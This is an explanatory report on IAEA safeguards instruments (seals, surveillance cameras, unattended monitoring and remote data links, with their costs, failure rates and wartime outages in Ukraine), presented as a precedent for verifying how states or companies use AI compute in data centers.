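# IAEA unattended and remote monitoring as a precedent for AI data centers

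## What IAEA safeguards are and why they came to rely on instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna with about 180 member states. Its jobs since 1957 have been to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to check that states do not use civilian nuclear material and plants to make weapons. Safeguards are the measures it uses to check this. Inspectors visit plants, count and measure the material, and compare their results with what the state has reported. Between visits the IAEA relies on instruments: seals on containers, cameras over storage ponds, and radiation counters along the routes that fuel takes through a plant. Some of these send their data to IAEA offices, and others store it until an inspector comes.

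People who design verification for AI agreements often cite this record. In their schemes, a state or company would declare how it uses its compute, the processing power, mainly from specialized chips, that trains and runs AI models. An outside body would have to check the declaration without stationing inspectors in the data center permanently or learning trade secrets. The IAEA has done something like this for decades in more than thirty countries, running its own instruments inside sensitive plants with the host states' consent. No treaty provides for monitoring compute today, so operating experience has to come from another field.

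### What states agree to

Most safeguards obligations come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Parties to the regional treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones and to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have the same duty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The standard agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in the country. The host state reports what material it has and where, submits the design of each plant, and lets inspectors check both.

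Under this arrangement, inspectors checked only declared material, so they had little chance of finding the undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea that came to light in the early 1990s. In 1997 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved a model additional protocol. A state that adopts one reports on much more, including its uranium mines, research, imports and exports. Inspectors also gain what the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) tutorial calls complementary access, the authority to go to sites beyond those open to them under the basic agreement. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

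Some states have narrower arrangements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items and plants. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) volunteer selected plants for safeguards and may later withdraw material. So the United States and China, where most of the largest AI data centers are, are among the states with the lightest safeguards obligations.

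States with little or no nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which simplifies safeguards procedures. In 2005 the Board decided that the protocol's original 1974 text was a weakness, and revised it. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the old text.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

Safeguards begin with accounts of nuclear material, which a plant's operator keeps and the national authority reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then check those accounts. For example, if the accounts for a reactor's storage pond list 400 spent fuel assemblies, the inspector checks that the pond matches the design on file, counts the assemblies, and examines some of them by non-destructive assay, which measures their radiation from outside without taking a sample. Before leaving, the inspector may put a seal on the pond's cover or service a camera pointed at the pond.

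At headquarters, a group of specialists for each state compares the state's reports with the inspection results and looks for contradictions. The IAEA also uses laboratory samples, readings from remotely monitored equipment, commercial satellite images and trade data. Once a year it publishes a conclusion for each group of states, and the wording depends on how much access those states have granted.

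For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, which is the strongest finding it can make. Each of these states had an additional protocol. For 92 others it concluded only that *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities. Sixty-one of those also had an additional protocol, but the IAEA was still evaluating whether they were hiding anything. Such evaluations can take years. In June 2026 the EEAS (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, again counted 75 states with the strongest conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. For 2024 the IAEA drew limited conclusions for the eight states with voluntary or item-specific arrangements, and none for 15 states with the old small quantities protocol.

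More equipment would do little to move a state from the weaker finding to the stronger one, because the IAEA installs equipment at places the state has declared. The standard example is Syria, which the Board found in non-compliance in June 2011 for building an undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour. The IAEA had no reason to put seals or cameras in a building it did not know about.

### Significant quantities, timeliness goals and continuity of knowledge

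IAEA planners judge how much missing material matters using a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which needs a great deal of further processing. At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 240,530 significant quantities under safeguards. Plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, get extra scrutiny if their stock or throughput exceeds one significant quantity. The IAEA regularly draws up a balance of the material at these plants and tests statistically whether the state's figures agree with its own measurements.

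The IAEA also sets timeliness goals, because detecting a diversion is of little use once the material is in a bomb. Each goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of a given kind of material, and it is shorter for material closer to weapon use. The goal is one month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA reminded the Iranian government in a letter of 30 July 2025, cited in a later report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). It is three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and a year for natural uranium. These goals determine how often material is checked, so a store of highly enriched uranium needs a check roughly every month, whether by an inspector or an instrument.

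Since the 2010s the IAEA has also planned safeguards for each state as a whole. Its specialists identify the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material and estimate whether each would take two years or less (near term), two to five years (medium term), or five or more (long term). The IAEA checks short routes and sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell.

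Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered material or equipment since the last check. In the illustration above, an inspector who counted 400 assemblies in March and finds the seal intact in June can rely on the March count. If the seal is broken, the inspector has to count and measure again. The IAEA calls the devices that maintain this record, mainly seals and cameras, containment and surveillance.

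*Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the first goal of any visit to Iran after the war there would be to check whether the IAEA's seals on material it had already inspected were still intact, and whether any material was missing. If the seals are intact, inspectors can still rely on much of their older record; otherwise, they must re-establish what they know about that stock.

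### Unattended recording and remote transmission

The IAEA distinguishes unattended monitoring from remote data transmission. An unattended monitoring system consists of instruments left in a plant to record with no inspector present. Remote data transmission means sending data from such instruments to the IAEA's offices. A plant can have unattended monitoring without remote transmission. According to the IAEA, it receives the data over a secure link in real time, or its inspectors review them on site during the next inspection and check whether the operator did what it had declared.

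At the end of 2024, the IAEA had cameras operating or ready for use at 231 facilities but remote transmission at only 167, so at least 64 facilities had cameras without a remote link. Remote transmission also needs separate approval. The IAEA approved its routine use at the light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates only in the year to June 2025.

A remote link makes a large difference to timeliness. Suppose a camera without a link watches a store of nuclear material that an inspector visits every three months. If somebody takes material out the day after a visit, the camera records it, but nobody sees the pictures for nearly three months, too late to meet a detection goal of one month. With a link, a reviewer in Vienna could see them within days. The IAEA would also learn sooner if the camera broke down, because instruments send state-of-health data, signals that show whether they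 are working. A link can spare inspectors some travel as well.

With or without a link, the IAEA can use the pictures as evidence only if it can show that they came from the stated instrument and that nobody altered them. This authentication is technically harder than recording, because the instrument is usually in a building that belongs to the inspected party.

### Why instruments spread

Limited money was a large part of the reason the IAEA came to rely on instruments. The agency grew quickly during the 1970s as states joined the NPT, and the governments that paid for it began to worry about its size. In 1985 the Geneva Group, made up of the UN's largest contributors, recommended zero real growth, meaning that budgets should rise only with inflation. Governments have made exceptions since, such as after the Chernobyl accident, but the IAEA's budget has stayed close to flat in real terms.

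The safeguards workload has grown. An IAEA brochure hosted by the American Nuclear Society lists 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material and 1,314 facilities and other locations for 2018. By 2024, the amount of material had grown by 13 percent and the number of sites had reached 1,388. Spent fuel accumulates as long as reactors run, so this part of the workload grows even when no country builds anything new.

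The IAEA measures its field effort in person-days of inspection. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility during one day, for at most eight hours. A large enrichment or reprocessing plant runs day and night, so a person-day covers at most a third of its daily operation. Refuelling a light-water reactor can take weeks, and the IAEA gives it as an example of an operation that cameras and radiation detectors record so that inspectors need not be there. In 2024 the IAEA spent 14,777 days in the field, or fewer than eleven days per site. Planners send inspectors mostly to sensitive plants, so the number of days varies widely between sites, but no plausible budget would keep inspectors at every site all the time.

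The IAEA first left instruments running in the plants between visits. In 1998 it began routinely transmitting data remotely, which it then called remote monitoring, and better communications networks later made links practical at more sites. Some new plants are now designed with the instruments included. For a plant under construction in Japan that will make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, the draft safeguards approach depends heavily on unattended measurement with remote transmission, and the IAEA has been preparing the equipment to fit the operator's building schedule.

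War has become another reason to rely on instruments. The IAEA says cameras, unattended systems and remote data collection have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where fighting has hampered inspectors' access to nuclear sites. These systems were already in place when the fighting began, and they still had power and a connection. Installing them later would have been very hard.

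### The equipment in place today

The latest full set of counts is for the end of 2024. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a few figures for 2025, taken from a video the IAEA showed in Vienna in November 2026. The IAEA published a shorter list for 2023.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations under safeguards | 1,314 | – | 1,388 | – |
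| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 | 1,359 | nearly 1,400 |
| Seals | 24,800 | 26,000 | about 25,800 | more than 24,000 |
| Unattended monitoring systems | – | – | 180 | – |
| Facilities with remote data transmission | 137 | 165 | 167 | – |
| Field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 | 3,155 | nearly 3,000 |
| Source | American Nuclear Society | IAEA | IAEA | Xinhua |

The IAEA lists cameras separately, so the 180 unattended systems are mostly radiation counters and other sensors. They were installed at 64 facilities or regional offices in 26 states. Remote links reached 32 states and carried 1,927 streams of data.

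The number of facilities with remote links rose by about a fifth between 2018 and 2024, while the number of cameras fell by 13 percent. Part of that fall may reflect a change in how cameras are counted. The IAEA now reports separately on 411 "joint use" cameras, which belong to national or regional authorities and are shared with the IAEA.

The IAEA added links over these six years, but its field effort also rose, from 13,612 days to 14,777. This fits with instruments helping the IAEA keep up with more material and more plants, but not with instruments replacing inspectors. Only about one safeguarded site in eight had a link in 2024, and many of the others are small and hold little material.

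At the end of June 2025, the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 active items on its register, from laboratory machines and software to devices in the field, and had paid more than €259 million for them. The IAEA expects that from the late 2020s, replacing this equipment will cost more than its members have contributed for that purpose in the past.

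## Seals, from metal cups to electronic fiber-optic loops

The IAEA checks about 26,000 seals a year. The seals do not prevent access, and a worker with wire cutters can open most of them in seconds, as North Korean staff did in 2002. But it is hard to close the container again without the next inspector noticing. Hymel (2014) wrote "Seals are not locks!" in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops seals. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) compares a seal to the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, which cannot stop a poisoner but warns the buyer of tampering.

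An inspector who returns to a seal has to determine whether it is the one the IAEA attached or a copy, and whether anyone has opened it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 manual, a sealing system consists of the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal, and inspectors must examine all of them. A seal can be intact even though someone has cut a hole in the back of the box and patched it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) rated the container as important as the seal and said the problem still got too little attention. Part of the difficulty is that the plants, not the IAEA, choose most of the containers.

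### Metal cup seals, checked in Vienna

The oldest type still in use is a copper and brass cup no larger than a coin. The IAEA adopted it in 1966 by modifying a US tax authority seal. Before a seal goes into the field, staff mark the inside of its cap with random scratches and a smear of solder, then photograph the marks, which serve as a fingerprint. At the plant, the inspector loops a wire through the lid or door, brings both ends into the base of the seal, and snaps the cap shut.

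On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and container for damage, cuts the wire, and attaches a new seal. Staff at headquarters then open the old seal and compare the marks inside with the original picture. The IAEA cannot confirm that the seal was genuine until then, so if it turns out to be a copy, an inspector has to return to the plant and measure the material again. For highly enriched uranium, which has a timeliness goal of one month, transporting the seal to Vienna uses up part of that month.

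The metal seal is cheap and survives rough conditions, but nobody can read it remotely. Checking it takes a lot of labor because people compare pictures of it by eye, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes the cost of this work as substantial.

For closures of a day or less, inspectors use an adhesive seal, a tape that is visibly damaged if someone peels it off. Sandia put the IAEA's use at about 12,000 adhesive seals and 18,000 metal seals a year.

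### Fiber-optic and ultrasonic seals, checked on site

Inspectors can verify a COBRA seal in place, without sending it to Vienna. The seal uses a loop of plastic optical fiber made of many strands. Closing it cuts some of the strands at random, so light sent through the loop produces a pattern of bright and dark points that is different for every seal. The inspector photographs the pattern right after closing the seal and compares that photograph with a new one on each later visit.

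COBRA seals cost more than metal ones, take longer to install, and are sensitive to radiation. According to Sandia, the IAEA used only about 1,200 a year. An inspector still has to stand next to the seal to read it.

Much of the world's spent fuel lies under water, where neither type works well. There the IAEA uses a sealing bolt, which replaces one of the ordinary bolts on a container lid. The bolt contains randomly arranged metal discs and a pin that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. The inspector holds a reader against it, sends ultrasonic pulses through it, and compares the echoes with those recorded at installation. The reader can detect a broken pin and still identify the bolt. These bolts tolerate radiation and can last for decades.

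### Electronic seals that log each opening

A passive seal, which needs no power while attached, can show that somebody opened a container but not when. It also has to be replaced after every opening, which makes it awkward for a door in regular use. Electronic seals record the time of each opening and don't have to be replaced afterward.

An early IAEA prototype seal allowed a crude form of remote reading. It displayed a code that changed with time, and only the inspector knew the correct sequence. An inspector in Vienna could therefore telephone the plant, ask what the display showed, and learn whether anyone had opened the seal, without having to trust the person on the line. The first electronic seal to enter service, VACOSS, dates from the late 1970s.

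Its successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), sends a pulse of laser light around a fiber loop about eight times a second. If a pulse fails to return, the seal records the date and time and how long the loop stayed open. The light-carrying fiber is nine thousandths of a millimeter thick, and according to the IAEA's 2011 manual, there was no known way to splice it between two pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometer long, so it can run through many lids or doors.

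A cheat might attack the electronics instead of the loop to make the seal send false reports. The housing therefore contains switches and a foil of fine wires that detect drilling or opening. If they detect either, the seal erases the secret keys that authenticate its messages. A backup battery, which lasts about ten years, is there only to ensure that this erasure always works. The main batteries last about two years, so even this seal needs occasional visits unless the plant supplies power.

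EOSS can send its log to the IAEA over a remote link, and opening the seal can trigger a camera. Without a link, the next inspector reads the log on site. According to Hymel, electronic seals typically cost more than passive ones, need a reading system, and may need maintenance.

They also let plant staff do some of the work. The 2011 manual allowed an operator to attach an EOSS seal if an inspector verified it before anyone took it off. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes the general rule that operators may apply seals or remove them, but not both. If they did both, no independent person would ever see the seal closed. At Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where casks will arrive about once a day for decades, the rule would require an inspector at one end of the journey or the other almost every day. Sandia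 researchers have been working on seals reliable enough for operators to handle at both ends.

The IAEA has started to replace EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. EOSS relied on an older kind of cryptography, in which the seal and its reader share a secret. The new seal uses asymmetric cryptography, so a reader can check a message without holding any secret that would let it forge one. That makes it easier for the IAEA to share a seal with a national authority that it does not fully trust.

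### The new passive seal

Most containers do not need an electronic seal, so the IAEA also looked for a better metal cup seal. In 2020 it published about 40 requirements for the new seal. Its body had to survive a 1.2-meter fall, a person stepping on it, and up to three years at temperatures from −50 to +150 °C. In 2022 the IAEA presented its own design, the field verifiable passive seal, made of aluminum and polycarbonate. It attaches without tools and needs no battery or maintenance.

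According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) issue, the inspector enters the location into a handheld reader when attaching the seal and takes three reference photographs of the patterns etched into the seal. The reader sends these to headquarters. On the next visit the inspector takes new photographs, and comparing them with the reference photographs shows at once whether someone has tampered with the seal. The reader also records where, when and by whom each seal was attached and checked, which staff used to write by hand.

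The IAEA intends this seal to replace every metal cup. Wider use was due to begin in 2023, and in August 2025 the IAEA still described the replacement as gradual. The new seal does not have to be sent to Vienna for checking, but inspectors still have to visit the plant, and the seal does not show when it was opened.

Sandia's comparisons rank the older seals by cost without giving prices, so the table can show only the order.

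| | What shows tampering or a copy | Where the IAEA checks it | When the answer comes | Cost | Remote reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cup | Scratches and solder inside the cap; state of the wire | Vienna, after removal | After the seal reaches headquarters | Low to buy, high to check | No |
| COBRA | Light pattern from cut fibers | At the plant | During the visit | Above the metal cup | No |
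| EOSS | Break in the light loop; erased keys | At the plant or from a distance | During the visit, or soon after the event with a link | Above passive seals | Yes |
| Field verifiable passive seal | Etched patterns compared with photographs | At the plant | During the visit | – | No |

### How many seals the IAEA checks, and how many fail

In 2021 inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, more than 17,000 of them passive. Metal cups alone once accounted for about 20,000 a year.

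The IAEA's public yearly figures do not include how many seals its inspectors found broken, missing or impossible to judge. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the system, because the number of false alarms determines how much work a seal saves. If 1 percent of the roughly 25,800 seals in the 2024 total had these problems, there would be about 258 cases a year to explain.

The nearest published number is an availability above 99.9 percent for the year to June 2025, pooled across electronic seals, cameras, radiation instruments and unattended systems. The IAEA calculates it by dividing failures by the number of times it used a system. The figure covers equipment that stopped working, so it would not include a metal seal torn off by a passing cart.

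A seal can look suspicious for many innocent reasons. Wires snag, batteries run down, radiation clouds optical fiber, and staff may have to open a sealed valve in an emergency. White and colleagues documented another problem in their own prototype, which was filled with colored beads that turn black on contact with air so that any hole would be obvious at a glance. Of 83 seals built for testing, one turned black with no tampering, and four more did when the team threaded the wire through. The rest then began to darken with age. After three or four months at room temperature, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for opened seals, and heat, ultraviolet light and radiation sped up the darkening. The team traced the fault to the soft plugs around the wire.

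This prototype never entered service, so its failure rate cannot be applied to the IAEA's seals. It does show that any seal sensitive enough to react to a tiny hole may also react to its own aging. When a seal has reacted, an inspector usually cannot tell why by looking at it and has to measure the material again.

### Defeated seals and the IAEA's response

Independent testers, including a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, have defeated many types of seal, and the IAEA does not treat any seal as unbeatable. Its manual requires an independent body to look for weaknesses in every type of seal it authorizes, and in every unattended monitoring system. These assessments are separate from tests of whether a seal survives heat and frost. When PNNL, another US government laboratory, tested seals for a store of weapon material at Mayak in Russia, it checked only how they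 withstood the environment, while Los Alamos assessed their vulnerability. Publishing the findings of vulnerability assessments would help anyone trying to cheat, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the seals.

The IAEA also combines measures so that a cheater has to defeat several at once. It can point a camera at a sealed door, or put two different types of seal on one container. One recent design for dry storage casks combines an ultrasonic bolt and a fiber-optic loop in one device. Inspectors also seal the cabinets that hold the IAEA's own cameras and computers.

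Finally, the IAEA changes seal designs. White and colleagues argue that the longer a design is in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness found in it. By that standard, the metal cup seal, now around 60 years old, has stayed in use far too long. Regularly replacing individual seals also helps, because it gives a cheat less time to prepare an attack on any one of them.

Part of the redesign eliminates individual seals. Inspectors often have to attach them on top of tall casks or in areas with high radiation, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a list of development projects for which it seeks outside support. A laser curtain can monitor a whole storage area and record anything that enters it. By the end of 2024, such curtains were working at five facilities in four states. The IAEA also has a laser scanner that maps the surface of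 individual containers, which inspectors used on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

### A store that inspectors need not recount

An example with illustrative figures shows how much work a seal can save. Suppose a vault with a door and a loading hatch holds 200 cans of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA has to check every month. An inspector reads the label on each can, at two minutes per can, and measures 20 of them by non-destructive assay, at 20 minutes each. This takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, or two person-days. Doing it every month would take 160 hours a year.

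Now the inspector puts one electronic seal on the door and another on the hatch. In February the inspector reads both logs, checks the walls for holes, and leaves after an hour. If neither seal recorded an opening, the January count is still valid for all 200 cans. The whole year takes 24 hours and 20 minutes, about 85 percent less. Person-days fall only from 24 to 13, because a one-hour visit still counts as a person-day. To save more, the IAEA would have to skip some visits, which requires reading the seals remotely.

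If the January check included laboratory analysis of samples, an intact seal also lets the IAEA keep relying on that result without sampling again. Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis, against 1 to 10 percent for non-destructive assay.

Seals save inspectors less work once the operator needs the material. If the operator declares that staff will take out five cans, the log may show that the door was open from 9:10 to 9:40, but not whether five cans left or fifteen. Unless a camera recorded the move, the inspector has to count again. Seals are therefore useful for stores that stay shut for months, but of little use in rooms where people work every day.

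Seals can also break by accident. Suppose each seal has a 1 percent chance of doing so per month. With two seals and eleven monthly checks, there is about a one-in-five chance of at least one unplanned recount in the year, which reduces the saving only slightly. The inspector could instead seal every can, so that a broken seal would cast doubt on one can rather than the whole vault. But 200 seals at the same rate would produce an average of two false alarms a month. Each would take only about 20 minutes of measurement, plus the time needed to ask the operator how the seal broke. Sealing every chip or rack in a data center would require far more seals and, at the same failure rate, produce far more false alarms.

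## Surveillance cameras, and how often monitoring equipment fails

The IAEA puts cameras in rooms where staff open the door every day, because a seal is of little help there. A camera over a storage pond can show whether anyone brought in a cask, the heavy shielded container used to transport spent fuel. If nobody did, the last inspector's count still holds, even though the camera cannot count the fuel itself. If there is a gap in the pictures, inspectors can no longer rely on that count, because a cask could have come and gone unseen. An inspector who finds a broken scale can fix it and weigh the material again, but cannot recover pictures that a camera failed to take.

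A camera has to run for as long as the inspector is away. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* gives three months as an example.

### From film to digital cameras

The IAEA had used 8-mm film cameras for 18 years when it chose a video system to replace them. It considered the film cameras cheap, easy to use and highly reliable, but said that video held more pictures of better quality, needed less light, and put the date and time on each picture.

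Each picture wears a film camera a little. Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, concluded that the number of frames a camera takes before it fails is a better measure of its reliability than the number of months it runs. A hypothetical camera that lasts 20,000 frames on average would fail after about 139 days at one picture every ten minutes, and after about 278 days at one every 20 minutes. The paper's published abstract contains no actual failure rates.

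By the early 1990s the IAEA was struggling to get spare parts for its analog equipment, and it began to develop digital cameras. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports that field tests of the cameras ran for 170 unit-months, equivalent to ten cameras running for 17 months, and produced one failure. The IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998.

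One failure in 170 months is weak evidence of high reliability. If failures come at random, a camera that fails every 36 months on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing no more than once in this test. The test also left out the condition that later caused the trouble.

Within a year, cameras in the field began to change the dates and times on their pictures and lose their settings. The designer suspected a timing circuit and issued new software in December 1999, but cameras with that software failed in the same way between March and June 2000. Investigators could not reproduce the fault with magnetic pulses or electrical disturbances. In August 2000, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute bombarded a camera with neutrons and saw every symptom. Radiation was flipping bits in the processors and memory chips. The IAEA's specification had not mentioned radiation, so the developer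 had not designed for it, and the IAEA had installed cameras in places with high neutron doses.

By then the IAEA had more than 200 of these units and was spending about $2.5 million a year on digital cameras. The US government paid over $500,000 more to find and correct the fault, not counting independent testing. Even for the later tests, the testing company got its information about conditions inside the plants by telephone. Those tests found that the system could cope with heat, humidity, vibration and dropped power, but confirmed that radiation was a weakness.

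The IAEA's current surveillance camera, the Next Generation Surveillance System, took more than five years to develop, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014). The IAEA had installed 532 by the end of 2015 and 1,031 by the end of 2019, and in August 2025 it described the changeover as almost complete. Replacing the previous generation has taken more than a decade, and the IAEA was already working on requirements for the next one, which it expects to need after 2028.

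The changeover also helps explain why the IAEA's count of its own cameras has fallen since 2018. Some of the new cameras are joint-use, and the IAEA has taken back old units that it owned.

### Taking and protecting the pictures

A surveillance camera can take still pictures at a fixed interval, which has to be shorter than the least time needed to remove the nuclear material. If lifting a cask out of a pond takes at least 30 minutes, a camera with a ten-minute interval records at least three pictures of the job. It also takes 144 pictures a day, nearly all of an unchanged room.

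Alternatively, an electronic seal can trigger the camera when somebody opens it, or a radiation detector can trigger it when material passes. PNNL simulated radiation from passing uranium cylinders and concluded that using it to record their movements should not be difficult. Triggering reduces the number of empty pictures, but if the detector fails, the camera misses the movement unless the camera also takes timed pictures.

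The IAEA's current camera sits in a housing that reveals tampering, and a secure core inside protects the image sensor and critical electronics. The IAEA also describes three layers of cryptographic protection, in which the most important functions are signing and encryption. To sign a picture, the camera uses a secret key to compute a code from it. The IAEA can later check that code, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel. Encryption scrambles the picture so that only someone with the right key can view it, which protects the operator's secrets on the way to Vienna.

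This works best when the sensor and the signing electronics sit in the same box. In hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material, the IAEA uses miniature analog cameras connected by cable to the secure electronics. Someone could feed a false signal into the cable, so the IAEA's equipment sends test signals along it, and their reflections change if anyone interferes with it. An outside assessment of this method ended in 2020, but the IAEA's plan for 2022–2023 still listed adding the results to its picture review software as future work.

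A valid signature does not prove that the scene in front of the lens is real. If someone placed a good photograph of the pond in front of the camera, the resulting image would still be correctly signed. Cameras that measure distance with their own light would make this much harder and would also work in the dark. The IAEA has been evaluating them for the next generation of surveillance cameras.

The current camera has long-lasting batteries, so it can keep working when the plant cuts power to it, but the IAEA has said that batteries that work reliably in extreme conditions are scarce. Neutrons, which made the first digital cameras fail, also affect the memory cards that store the current camera's pictures, and in 2022 the IAEA planned to fit about 250 cameras with neutron shields.

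### The published failure record

The IAEA has changed its measure of reliability over time, so its figures for different years do not form a series.

| Equipment and period | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras, to the 1980s | None in the 1984 abstract | – |
| First digital cameras, field tests in the 1990s | 1 failure in 170 unit-months | Single units |
| Digital cameras, unattended systems and electronic seals, 2014 | More than 150 months between failures | Whole systems, including spare parts that take over |
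| The same equipment and non-destructive assay systems, 2019 | More than 99 percent availability | 1 − (system failures ÷ system uses) |
| The same, year to June 2025 | More than 99.9 percent availability | 1 − (system failures ÷ system uses) |

The target of 150 months between failures comes from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015), a restricted report to the Board of Governors that later became public. If each camera failed once every 150 months on average, the 1,563 cameras the IAEA had at the end of 2018 would have about 125 failures a year (1,563 × 12 / 150), or one every three days.

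That is only an illustration, because the 150-month target applied to systems, not cameras. In 2014 the IAEA had 1,354 cameras in 785 systems. The systems exceeded the target, so they should have failed fewer than 63 times that year. Many more individual cameras may have broken down, because the IAEA met its target by having other parts take over when one failed.

If data centers used 10,000 monitoring devices with the same average of 150 months between failures, there would be 800 failures a year, or more than two a day. Someone would have to work out whether each was a fault or an attack.

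By 2019 the IAEA had switched to availability as its measure (IAEA 2020). Availability depends on what counts as one "use" of a system, which the IAEA does not define in its reports. At 99.9 percent, a system fails once per 1,000 uses. If a use were a day, it would fail about every 33 months, far worse than the old target. If a use were a three-month inspection period, it would fail once in 250 years. Nobody outside the IAEA can tell from the published figure where the equipment falls between these two rates.

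There is also no public failure rate for the current camera alone, because the IAEA's figures combine it with other equipment. The effects of failures are even less well documented, since the equipment chapters of the 2014 and 2019 reports do not count the inspection goals the IAEA missed because pictures were lost.

The reports do show how much upkeep the equipment needs. According to IAEA (2016), technicians made 38 trips in 2015 and spent 407 days in the field installing, replacing or maintaining cameras, or about half a day for each of 863 camera systems. The 162 unattended systems took 510 days, more than three days each. In 2018, technical work on all field equipment took about 1,004 days, not counting travel, or at least one day for every 14 days of verification.

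Reliability also depends on technicians being able to enter the country. During the Covid-19 pandemic, quarantine rules kept them away, and the IAEA started 2022 with a backlog of maintenance on less critical equipment.

### Why a second camera helps less than it seems

A second camera covers the same scene if the first breaks down, something blocks its view, or somebody knocks it out of position. Suppose each camera fails on average once every 150 months and a technician can repair it only at the next quarterly visit. Each camera then has about a 2 percent chance of failing in any quarter. If failures are independent, the chance that both cameras fail in the same quarter is 2 percent of 2 percent, or 0.04 percent. Across 785 locations, single cameras would leave about 63 gaps a year, and pairs would leave one or two.

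The calculation changes if both cameras in a pair draw power from the same circuit. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance in any quarter of a power cut that outlasts the batteries. Pairs would then leave about 17 gaps a year. Adding a third camera to every pair would reduce that only to about 16, because power cuts would cause nearly all the gaps. Longer-lasting batteries or a separate power supply would help far more than additional cameras.

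Such cuts can affect many sites at once. In November 2022, all of Ukraine's nuclear power plant sites lost outside power at the same time, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023). Equipment can also fail together for other reasons. Two of the first digital cameras in the same neutron field would have been vulnerable to the same fault, even with separate power supplies. A camera and a different kind of instrument, such as a seal, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

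Slow repairs also weaken redundancy, which is why Hooper and Kerr included repair time in their analysis. If a broken camera takes six months to replace instead of three, the second camera has twice as long to fail. In 2019 the IAEA had trouble with customs clearance for 14 percent of its equipment shipments outside the European Union, mostly in five states.

### Lost links in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested the data links, batteries and local storage together. Russian forces seized the closed Chornobyl plant on 24 February 2022. On 8 March, the IAEA said it was no longer receiving data from its monitoring systems there (The Moscow Times, *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems*, 2022).

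The interruption lasted two months. After Russian troops left, inspectors and technicians reached the site on 26 and 27 April, upgraded the equipment and set up new satellite links. The IAEA then reported that it had recovered the data from all unattended monitoring systems at the site, although one facility still needed work before it could resume transmissions. In May the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022) reported that transmission from Chornobyl was fully restored.

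The IAEA received the Chornobyl recordings late, but it did not lose them. How much the delay matters depends on the material. Two months is within the three-month timeliness goal for the plutonium in spent fuel, but it would be twice the one-month goal for a store of highly enriched uranium.

Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine's largest nuclear plant, was under Russian control but still had its Ukrainian staff when its data link to the IAEA failed on 30 May. *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2023), a notice from the Ukrainian operator Energoatom, reports that the occupiers had cut off the town's Ukrainian mobile networks, including Vodafone, which the IAEA had contracted to carry its data. Other plants' links had kept working, but this site's link depended on a single commercial carrier.

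The IAEA dated the repair to 12 June, but the operator, quoted in Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022), said the connection returned on 10 June. The operator also said the plant's protected servers had kept all the data and sent it once the link was restored. The IAEA downloaded the camera images from the gap so its inspectors could check that continuity of knowledge had been maintained. The link failed again from 25 June to 1 July, and the IAEA and the operator again restored it together.

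A smaller fault occurred at the South Ukraine plant that spring, when the link dropped briefly over a weekend. IAEA experts repaired it remotely with the operator's help.

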